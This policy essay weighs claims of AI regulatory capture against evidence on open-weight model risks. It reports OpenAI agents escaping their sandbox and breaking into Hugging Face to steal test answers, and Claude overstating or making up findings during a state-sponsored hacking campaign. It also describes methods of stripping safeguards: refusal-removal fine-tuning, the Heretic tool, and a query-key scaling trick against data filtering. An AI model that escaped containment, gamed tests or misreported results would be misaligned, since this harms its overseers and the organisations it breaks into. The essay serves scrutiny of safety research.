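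### Later versions of the charge

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to run an espionage campaign, and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were playing him. The Stack quotes him accusing Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Whether the study was dubious can be checked against evidence, but LeCun offered nothing to support his claim about Anthropic's alleged purpose.

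At the United Nations the following year, he said that the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons were "very widely overstated". He compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism". But a press copies what someone has written, whereas an AI agent can carry out the work itself. The dispute is about how much harm that could do, and the comparison assumes the answer he needs to prove.

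LeCun's language grew harsher that autumn. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him calling Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and describing effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with AI risk, as "super toxic". Calling Amodei "deluded" undermines LeCun's own charge, because it implies that Amodei believes his own warnings. LeCun also called talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That does not fit the theory that companies use fear to sell their products, though bad marketing could still win them favourable rules.

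LeCun's more damaging inconsistency is about the people who build AI. In 2023 he argued that anyone who wanted to regulate research must think the researchers "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil", and added, "They are not." In 2026 he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lacked a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and that paranoia was causing some of their staff to make poor decisions. If his 2026 view is right, he can no longer use one of his main arguments against regulating research.

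On 22 November 2026 LeCun shared a video of Amodei testifying before the Senate. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), reported his accompanying claim that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers of AI since GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to outlaw open models and keep control for himself. In the comments, LeCun described the people around Amodei as a messianic cult. The technology blog CellCog traced the video to a hearing on 25 July 2023, so it is not evidence of what Amodei was asking of Congress in late 2026.

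LeCun has interests of his own. He told TIME that working at Meta "colors my opinion, to some extent", and Meta was then the largest company giving its models away. He has since left and founded AMI Labs, which builds world models for industry, according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). In his United Nations speech, he said the company is based on the hypothesis that the next revolution will come from systems that can deal with the real world. He therefore gains if investors conclude that language models are limited, a claim that is also central to his argument that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

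But LeCun published the design behind this belief in 2022, years before he had the company. The Decoder also suggested that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself, not just defended it. Amodei's early warnings are evidence of the same kind.

### GPT-2 and the flood of fake news

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, when Amodei was one of its research leaders. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and could write passable paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, such as fake news, so at first it released only a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages, including one with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

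凤凰网 cites a New Scientist article from the day after the announcement, which argued that the fears were overblown because GPT-2 was no more dangerous than fakery that had existed for years. Researchers at Cornell University later measured the credibility of the model's text on a ten-point scale. The version released in August scored 6.72, and the full model scored 6.91.

Because the difference was so small, OpenAI gained little by holding back the full model for another three months. Both versions wrote fairly credible text, so the scores do not show that GPT-2 was harmless. Events after the release are better evidence for LeCun. He told TIME in 2023 that open generative models had been available for several years without the massive disinformation, cyberattacks or lethal pathogens that people had predicted. GPT-2 had been public for almost four years by then, and it had not filled the internet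 with fake news.

So LeCun is largely right about GPT-2. In OpenAI's defence, a nine-month delay did little harm, while publication could not be undone. The episode doesn't fit his account of Amodei's purpose well, because OpenAI ended it by releasing the full model to everyone, which would be odd if the aim were to outlaw open models. A false alarm about a weak model is also little evidence about much stronger ones.

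### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September of that year and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. They got Claude to help by pretending to do legitimate security testing and by splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

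Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. In one example from Anthropic's full report, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The company called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

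Anthropic's own head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, was more careful. He said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's results before it moved on. He estimated that without Claude the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

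Security researchers mainly complained that they could not check the story. Such reports usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker, but this one had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, added that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things" that defenders could already detect. Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and other partners. That may have helped those partners, but the public still could not check the story.

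Jen Easterly, the former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools, which is the most important question for marginal risk. Others doubted the story itself. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief had praised an earlier model for finding a serious flaw, and that the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix.

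"Dubious" was therefore a reasonable description of the public evidence in November 2025, but a less reasonable one of the whole episode. Missing details do not show that the attack was invented, and Anthropic published several facts that made its story less frightening. LeCun's claim about the report's purpose is even weaker. The report recommends that security teams use AI for defence and that companies share information, and it does not propose any restriction on open models. The hackers had used Anthropic's own closed model, so the story also embarrassed the company.

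### What models could do a year later

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and considered the model so good at hacking that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama", according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. If so, there was less reason to single out Mythos, but more people already had access to a dangerous ability, so his argument gives little reason to worry less about cyberattacks.

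Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence that June. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that no disaster had followed its launch. Epoch still found a large, real improvement in writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in, with Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend. It could not tell how much better Mythos was at discovering flaws because, according to the summary site jc-aiwiki, spending on the search had also risen sharply. LeCun may therefore have been right to doubt that Mythos was better at finding flaws, but its improvement in exploiting them was more than drama.

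The British government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has no model to sell. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos was the first model to complete its simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest one, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that the quickest took 5 hours and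 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, an error in the set-up gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict ordinary users. The last difference matters less for open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards themselves. Both Astra models are closed, but the result gives some idea of what an attacker could do with an open model of equal ability.

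The December result makes it much harder to call AI-run hacking a scare story, although it does not prove that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work in September 2025, since it concerns different, later models. LeCun's 2023 statement that models could not plan also now looks wrong, at least for this kind of work, because breaking into an unfamiliar network takes many steps that build on one another. The evidence on cyber danger now goes against the strong form of his risk claim. It is less certain how much damage criminals will do in practice, because defenders can use the same models.

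### From hacking to extinction

A model that can hack into a company is still far from being able to kill everyone. It would have to act against its developers' wishes on a large scale, overcome their attempts to stop it, and find some physical means of destruction. The hacking tests measure one skill that such a system might use, but none of these requirements.

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, is more relevant because nobody had told the agents to leave their isolated test environment, or sandbox. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and got out because their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

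He may well be right about the cause, and better engineering might prevent another such incident. But some researchers worry that AI can cause harm without any wish to dominate, and agents that break into other people's servers while pursuing an assigned task are an example. The incident also counts against LeCun's assurance that developers will not build what is unsafe, since one of the leading laboratories built both the agents and the sandbox that failed to contain them. It does not show that a more capable system would escape permanently, or that people could not switch it off.

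LeCun's central claim, that machines with built-in objectives will stay under control, is untested because nobody has built such a system with anything like human ability. His opponents cannot safely test their prediction either. He said he would take the debate seriously once a machine could learn as well as a cat, and he still cites the lack of domestic robots as a sign that this is far off. But a program could break into a computer network without understanding the physical world as well as a cat does.

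## Mozilla's statement that openness makes AI safer

Mozilla published a joint statement on 31 October 2023, two days after LeCun's long post and the day before the conference at Bletchley Park opened. Ng and LeCun both signed it, but it does not accuse any company. Its main claim is that open release makes AI safer, an argument that neither man had made central to his case.

### The text of the statement

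Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which is about a page long, begins by calling for openness, transparency and broad access to be "a global priority", to reduce both the present and the future harms of AI. The Center for AI Safety had used the same phrase about extinction in May.

The signatories concede that open models carry risks, because malicious people can abuse them and unprepared developers can deploy them badly. But they say proprietary technology has the same problems, and that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They give no example to support this last claim. Their comparison with proprietary technology is also weaker than it looks, because people may be able to abuse both kinds of model but do much more damage with one of them.

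The signatories call it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that tight proprietary control is the only protection against society-wide harm. Few people in the dispute took such an extreme position. Altman, for example, had proposed exempting open models below a threshold from regulation.

The statement warns that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and hurt competition and innovation. This mild version of the exclusion claim is hard to dispute because the statement does not say which rules would be the wrong kind. It adds that open models can inform public debate, and that the unsettled debate over what "open" means should not slow anyone down.

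The signatories ask for investment in a range of approaches, from open source to open science, to support independent research, give regulators tools to monitor large AI systems, and make it easier for new companies to build AI responsibly. They do not ask governments to reject a particular bill or exempt open models from the law, and they admit they disagree among themselves about how developers should release such models. They end with the slogan "openness is an antidote, not a poison".

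The statement does not discuss lobbying or anyone's sincerity. Its signatories do not dismiss the dangers of AI, so someone who feared extinction could have signed it without contradiction.

### Who signed

Mozilla counts 1,821 signatures on the statement and lists 82 of the names first. Many of these 82 signatories are academics and campaigners, such as Camille François of Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, and staff of the online rights groups Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now. None of the 82 gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google as an affiliation.

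Several other signatories had a commercial interest. Three people signed for Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and France's digital minister signed too. LeCun and his colleague Joelle Pineau signed for Meta. Hugging Face makes its money by hosting open models, and Anjney Midha worked for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Mozilla had founded an AI laboratory, Mozilla.ai. The academics had a professional interest, because they can study a model much more thoroughly with its weights.

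These groups are not natural allies, so it is hard to dismiss the statement as Meta's lobbying. But as with the extinction statement, the signatures only show that many informed people believed the claim.

### Mozilla's later accusations

Mozilla was less restrained a week later. In *A Third Way on AI* (2023), Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, and a co-author warned that some people were using the fear of extinction to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. One of the links in that warning leads to a Fortune article on Altman's Senate testimony, although Altman had proposed exempting weaker open models. Surman and his co-author recommended a middle course between "unbridled optimism" and "existential fear" that would combine well-designed regulation, open markets and open source.

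The post offers some evidence for the openness claim, namely that open source had already exposed critical bugs in tools for building AI. But those tools are ordinary software, and a programmer can find mistakes by reading the source code. Nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way, so the good record of open-source software is only a loose guide to open-weight models.

The next day, Surman (2023) told senators in *AI Insight Forum* that regulation must not build "regulatory moats" around the biggest companies, and that a restrictive licensing system would turn a few of them into AI's gatekeepers. He also said that many actors used openness "as a facade" to advance their interests, and that open-source developers should not escape binding rules. He wanted senators to be sceptical of claims, such as Ng's, that they should regulate only the applications of AI, because some faults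 come from the original model.

In March 2024 Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, organised a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, with nearly 50 signatories. The signatories asked her to judge open models by the risks they add beyond those of closed ones. They also wanted policy to focus more on applications than on models, which is in tension with what Surman had told the Senate. In its announcement of the letter, Mozilla (2024) wrote that behind the arguments for closed systems was "a clear agenda to stifle competition", but it cited no document or witness for this claim about motive. Mozilla later opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024.

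### How to measure marginal risk

The letter to Raimondo relied on research from Stanford and Princeton. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of that research. It divides the assessment of marginal risk into six steps, which are easiest to follow in one of its examples, fake sexual images of real people.

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out. Here, individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures.
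2. Establish how large the problem already is without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. List the existing defences. Social media platforms can take images down, and a non-profit helps them coordinate.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can fine-tune an open image model, which means training it further on a few examples, until it can depict a specific person. Amateurs can then use the result, and there were already real victims. The developer of a closed model can block such requests.
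5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading, though hosts can remove versions made for this purpose.
6. State what remains uncertain. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will keep misusing the ones already released.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and the defences poor. They concluded that the marginal risk was low for software that searches automatically for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use open models for the same work. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools.

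The group also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot by itself show that open models have added to a danger. At least nine of the 25 researchers had signed Mozilla's statement. This makes the group's finding on sexual images more credible, because it goes against the statement's slogan.

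The method has limits, most of which they stated themselves. It gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, so their work does not bear on the extinction debate.

### The Commerce Department's report

Biden's executive order had told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that July. According to the NTIA's fact sheet (2024), the government should watch for new risks but should not restrict the weights of models then available. The agency wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it, and it kept open "the option to restrict" certain classes of weights later.

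Supporters of open models got the policy they wanted from the NTIA, but the agency did not find that openness makes AI safer. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's admission that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult", and that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models. The recommendation reflected the lack of evidence in mid-2024 and is of little help with the much stronger models of 2026.

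### Research that needs the weights

Some safety research is impossible without access to a model's weights. To study how a model works internally, researchers have to inspect and alter it, which they cannot do through a chat window. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safety filters can also hinder research, such as studies that need a model to imitate toxic behaviour online.

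Surman gave the Senate an example in which open models helped to test closed ones. Researchers had used open models to develop a way of getting past safety filters that also worked on popular commercial chatbots. The companies learned of a weakness they could try to repair. But the example also supports the other side, since a criminal could have made the same discovery and kept quiet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this among the dangers of open weights, since attackers can study them to find flaws in similar closed models that would be harder to find through a monitored service.

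### Hugging Face's defence in July 2026

The best-known case for openness comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone outside OpenAI knew who was responsible, describes how an autonomous AI system entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

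Hugging Face used AI to spot the intrusion and then to reconstruct it from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first sent the log to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't tell a victim from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. They finished in hours work that usually takes days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

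Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role and named GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype among the models involved. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could test them. They escaped through an unknown flaw in another company's software and went to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

So an open model helped to investigate damage that closed models had caused. The case also undermines the assumption that defenders will have better access than attackers to the best tools, because the safeguards on closed models held back only the defenders. It is strong evidence that open weights can be useful in an emergency, though it comes from a company whose business depends on them.

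The incident is weaker evidence that openness makes AI safer in general. Hugging Face itself wrote that it was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models. A provider can also solve the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme afterwards. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as defenders can, and Z.ai cannot see how they use it.

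### Removing the safeguards

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows how common it has become to deliberately remove the safeguards from open models. It found 3,471 such modified models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 smaller copies made for ordinary computers. In November 2025, a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command. The number of new modified models, not counting the smaller copies, then rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

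Because different people make the copies and keep them on different sites, a model usually survives when its original disappears. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. These figures show that safeguards on open models are easy to remove and that nobody can restore them, but not how many people were harmed or how many of the criminals could have done the same with a closed model.

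*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) defends openness by pointing out that closed models can have the same weakness. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service, and researchers once used OpenAI's service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This is a fair objection to the assumption that closed models are safe. But OpenAI could inspect the customers' examples, close their accounts or withdraw the service, and the developer of an open model can do none of this.

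### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI made the most careful attempt to measure the risk an open model might add, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a rich attacker would, instead of testing the model as released. They assumed the attacker had technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch.

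They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to almost zero without any loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to solve problems related to creating biological threats. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with those of other open models and of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger.

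In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In hacking, it scored below o3 on every test, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group agreed that the model had not reached "High".

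OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test design was demanding. The researchers gave hostile training to gpt-oss but not to rival open models, which would tend to exaggerate what gpt-oss added. The hacking result is now out of date, however, because it concerns the open models of 2025 and gives no assurance about an open model as strong as OpenAI's closed Astra models of late 2026.

Wallace and colleagues also identified a problem with judging models by marginal risk. If every new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release will pass a marginal risk test, but a series of them can raise the risk to a level that nobody would have approved in one step. They recommended that developers also consider a model's absolute risk.

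### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on general text, using different filters to remove documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8 to 9 percent of the documents. The filtered models performed much worse on questions about biological threats, but as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects.

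The group then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, while the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments). That is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a determined attacker could continue for much longer. The filtered models could also use dangerous information pasted into the prompt. An extra safeguard helped with that, but no safeguard withstood an attack that combined pasting with fine-tuning.

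Mildly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's ability in biology.

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, and in October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues published *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, which used those models to challenge the result. A language model determines which words to attend to by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. The researchers multiplied the weights for the queries by eight and divided those for the keys by eight. This leaves the products and the model's answers the same, but fine-tuning now changes the model at a different speed.

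After 293 updates, the altered filtered model answered 69.3 percent of its training questions correctly, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9 percent. Without the trick it had reached only 58.5 percent. Rosati and colleagues inferred that filtering may give little or no protection. Their figures do not quite support this, because on questions the models had not trained on, the altered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent, though with only three runs of each, that gap could be chance. Still, an attacker can apply the trick with almost no effort, so the original result now looks much less secure.

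The exchange is also the best example of what Mozilla's signatories had in mind. Outsiders tested a safety method and found a serious weakness in it, which they could not have done without access to the model's weights.

Others are extending the idea. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with a billion parameters, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the medical knowledge as after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models that work with proteins instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse only at viral proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Both results are encouraging, but the largest model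 in either study had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

### Which dangers openness reduces

Openness helps most against developers' mistakes and overconfidence, because outsiders can check what a company says about its model. The benefit depends on people doing that checking, and they often need the training data as well as the weights. The signatories were wrong about fake sexual images, because open models have made that problem worse and no later release can undo it.

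For hacking, open models help both attackers and defenders, and no study has established which side gains more. That may depend on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities both sides find. On biological weapons, the 2025 tests suggest that open models at the time added little to what was already available. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that they could soon cross critical danger thresholds.

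The claim that openness makes AI safer is least certain for the most serious risks. If a model began to act against its users' wishes, researchers with the weights would have a better chance of finding out why, but nobody could switch off every copy. No experiment has compared these two effects. Even for familiar kinds of misuse, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, a comparison Kapoor and colleagues had asked for almost three years earlier.

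## Venture investors on rules that favour large firms

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies, most of which fail, and make their money from the few that grow large. Several of them have attacked AI regulation for protecting companies that are already large. Their case combines the accusation that company heads use fear for profit with the exclusion claim, an economic argument about what rules cost small firms.

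### From Andreessen's essay to Lonsdale's warning

On 6 June 2023, three weeks after Altman's Senate testimony, Marc Andreessen of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared supporters of AI regulation to two groups that had supported Prohibition: "Baptists", who sincerely thought alcohol was ruining America, and "bootleggers", who stood to get rich by selling it illegally. He wrote that the bootleggers of AI were chief executives who would make more money if regulatory barriers created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

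Andreessen went further in a podcast that July, as Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*. He said big companies wanted a business in which nobody could compete without "fleets of lawyers", and that their lobbyists were trying to block open source as well as start-ups. He also said policymakers in Washington were working out how to ban open-source AI. His firm declined to say which big companies he meant, so nobody could check the accusation against any company's record.

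At a conference in Los Angeles in September 2023, Bill Gurley, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark, got the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Mollman reports that he quoted Stigler and then described what happened to Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had backed. Its wireless equipment would have let cities offer free internet access downtown, and hundreds of mayors were excited about it. According to Gurley, Verizon and Comcast then used lobbyists to get the Pennsylvania legislature to pass bills protecting them from such newcomers, and similar rules spread to other states.

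That story can be checked because Gurley named the companies and the state. His evidence about AI was less specific. He showed the audience a newspaper headline about Altman's testimony and said that leading companies were "spreading a negative open-source message" because they knew that open source was "their biggest threat". But Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down open-source projects.

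On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied to a post in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) quotes Sacks as accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he had also accused the company of making "woke AI". Whether Anthropic's models lean to the left has no bearing on whether the rules it supported kept competitors out.

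Not all investors agreed with Sacks. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, defended Anthropic. Hoffman had earlier signed a statement in support of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, so he evidently saw no contradiction between supporting open models and defending a company that wanted regulation.

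In September 2026 Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and founder of the investment firm 8VC, called what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing "very dangerous". Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy". He objected that people close to the two companies were funding outside groups that campaigned for stricter rules. At the same event he said he was proud to be an investor in Anthropic.

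Lonsdale's warning went partly against his own interest, since an oligopoly that included Anthropic would make his shares more valuable, and that is a reason to think he meant it. Andreessen feared that the rules would cost small firms too much, while Lonsdale feared that a few companies would have too much say in writing them. Exempting small firms would address Andreessen's concern but not Lonsdale's, because the largest companies could still have drafted the law.

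### The argument without the insults

"Bootlegger" and "fear-mongering" are claims about motive. In economics, a "cartel" is an agreement among competitors to keep prices up or output down, and none of these investors produced evidence of one.

To obey a rule, a company has to pay for lawyers, audits and paperwork, and part of that cost is the same whatever the company's size. A large company can spread that part over more sales. If the cost is high enough, some small companies will close and others will never start, and the large ones will keep customers they would otherwise have lost. Andreessen Horowitz made this economic argument in *The Precautionary Empire* (McCune, 2025), which describes regulation as a moat around the castle that established companies already occupy.

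Andreessen and McCune both give the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to restrain the big banks. McCune writes that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since then while the biggest banks have grown. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, largely through mergers, and many of these banks would probably have disappeared without the law. Blaming Dodd-Frank for the rest would require showing that it made small banks disappear faster.

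### A fixed cost as a share of revenue

If a rule costs every company the same amount, *F*, each year, the burden on a company with annual revenue *R* is *F/R*. The table uses an invented cost of $5 million a year, and its last column shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Burden with no exemption | Burden with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | none |
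| $499 million | 1% | none |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With no exemption, the smallest company bears 2,500 times the burden of the largest as a share of revenue. The rule would cost it a quarter of its revenue, which is more than most companies earn in profit, and could easily ruin it. The investors are right about this kind of rule.

The exemption removes the burden from the companies the investors say they are worried about. The heaviest burden relative to revenue now falls on a company that has just reached $500 million in revenue. It pays 1 percent of that revenue, 100 times the share a $50 billion company pays, but this is unlikely to ruin it. The exclusion claim is therefore much weaker, though it still has some force because the companies just above the threshold may have the best chance of catching the leaders.

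The exemption also gives companies a reason to stay small. Suppose a company with a 10 percent profit margin earns about $50 million on revenue of just under $500 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it has to pay the $5 million, and it will not earn $50 million again until its revenue reaches $550 million. Legislators can reduce this incentive by phasing in the duties or by charging for audits in proportion to revenue.

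The formula is incomplete, partly because costs usually differ between companies. A company with ten models has more to test than a company with one. Revenue is also a poor measure of what some AI developers can afford. A new laboratory may have raised billions of dollars from investors before it sells anything, and a revenue-based exemption would still cover it. A university may earn nothing from a model it publishes, but a law with a threshold based on computing power might still require it to comply.

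A bigger problem is that the investors treat small developers and open developers as the same. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world when it released Llama 2, and $5 million a year would have been negligible to it. A rule is more likely to stop such a company from publishing weights if it requires something impossible, such as the ability to recall every copy. That rule would exclude open models regardless of their developers' wealth, and a revenue exemption would protect only developers below the revenue threshold.

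### What happened under Europe's data protection law

No AI law has been in force long enough to show its effect on competition, so the best evidence comes from another field. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, limits how organisations collect and use personal data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. A company with €20 million in annual revenue could therefore be fined a full year's revenue, although most fines have been €10,000 or less.

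Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside companies that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, simulating a visitor from France, and recorded the outside companies each site used. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the average number per site had fallen about 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4.

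The sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers. Economists measure a market's concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny companies. This index rose 17 percent in the first week, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent among advertising companies. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

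This supports the investors, but the effect was small and mostly brief. The overall index peaked far below 2,500, the level at which American regulators then called a market highly concentrated, though the index combined suppliers of quite different services. By the end of 2018 the index had returned to its starting level. Only advertising remained noticeably more concentrated, by 6.3 percent.

Why the effect faded is unclear. Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the law, so they trust the sudden change in the first week more than the later figures. European regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and some sites may have gone back to their old suppliers after seeing others do so without penalty. Stricter enforcement might have made the change last.

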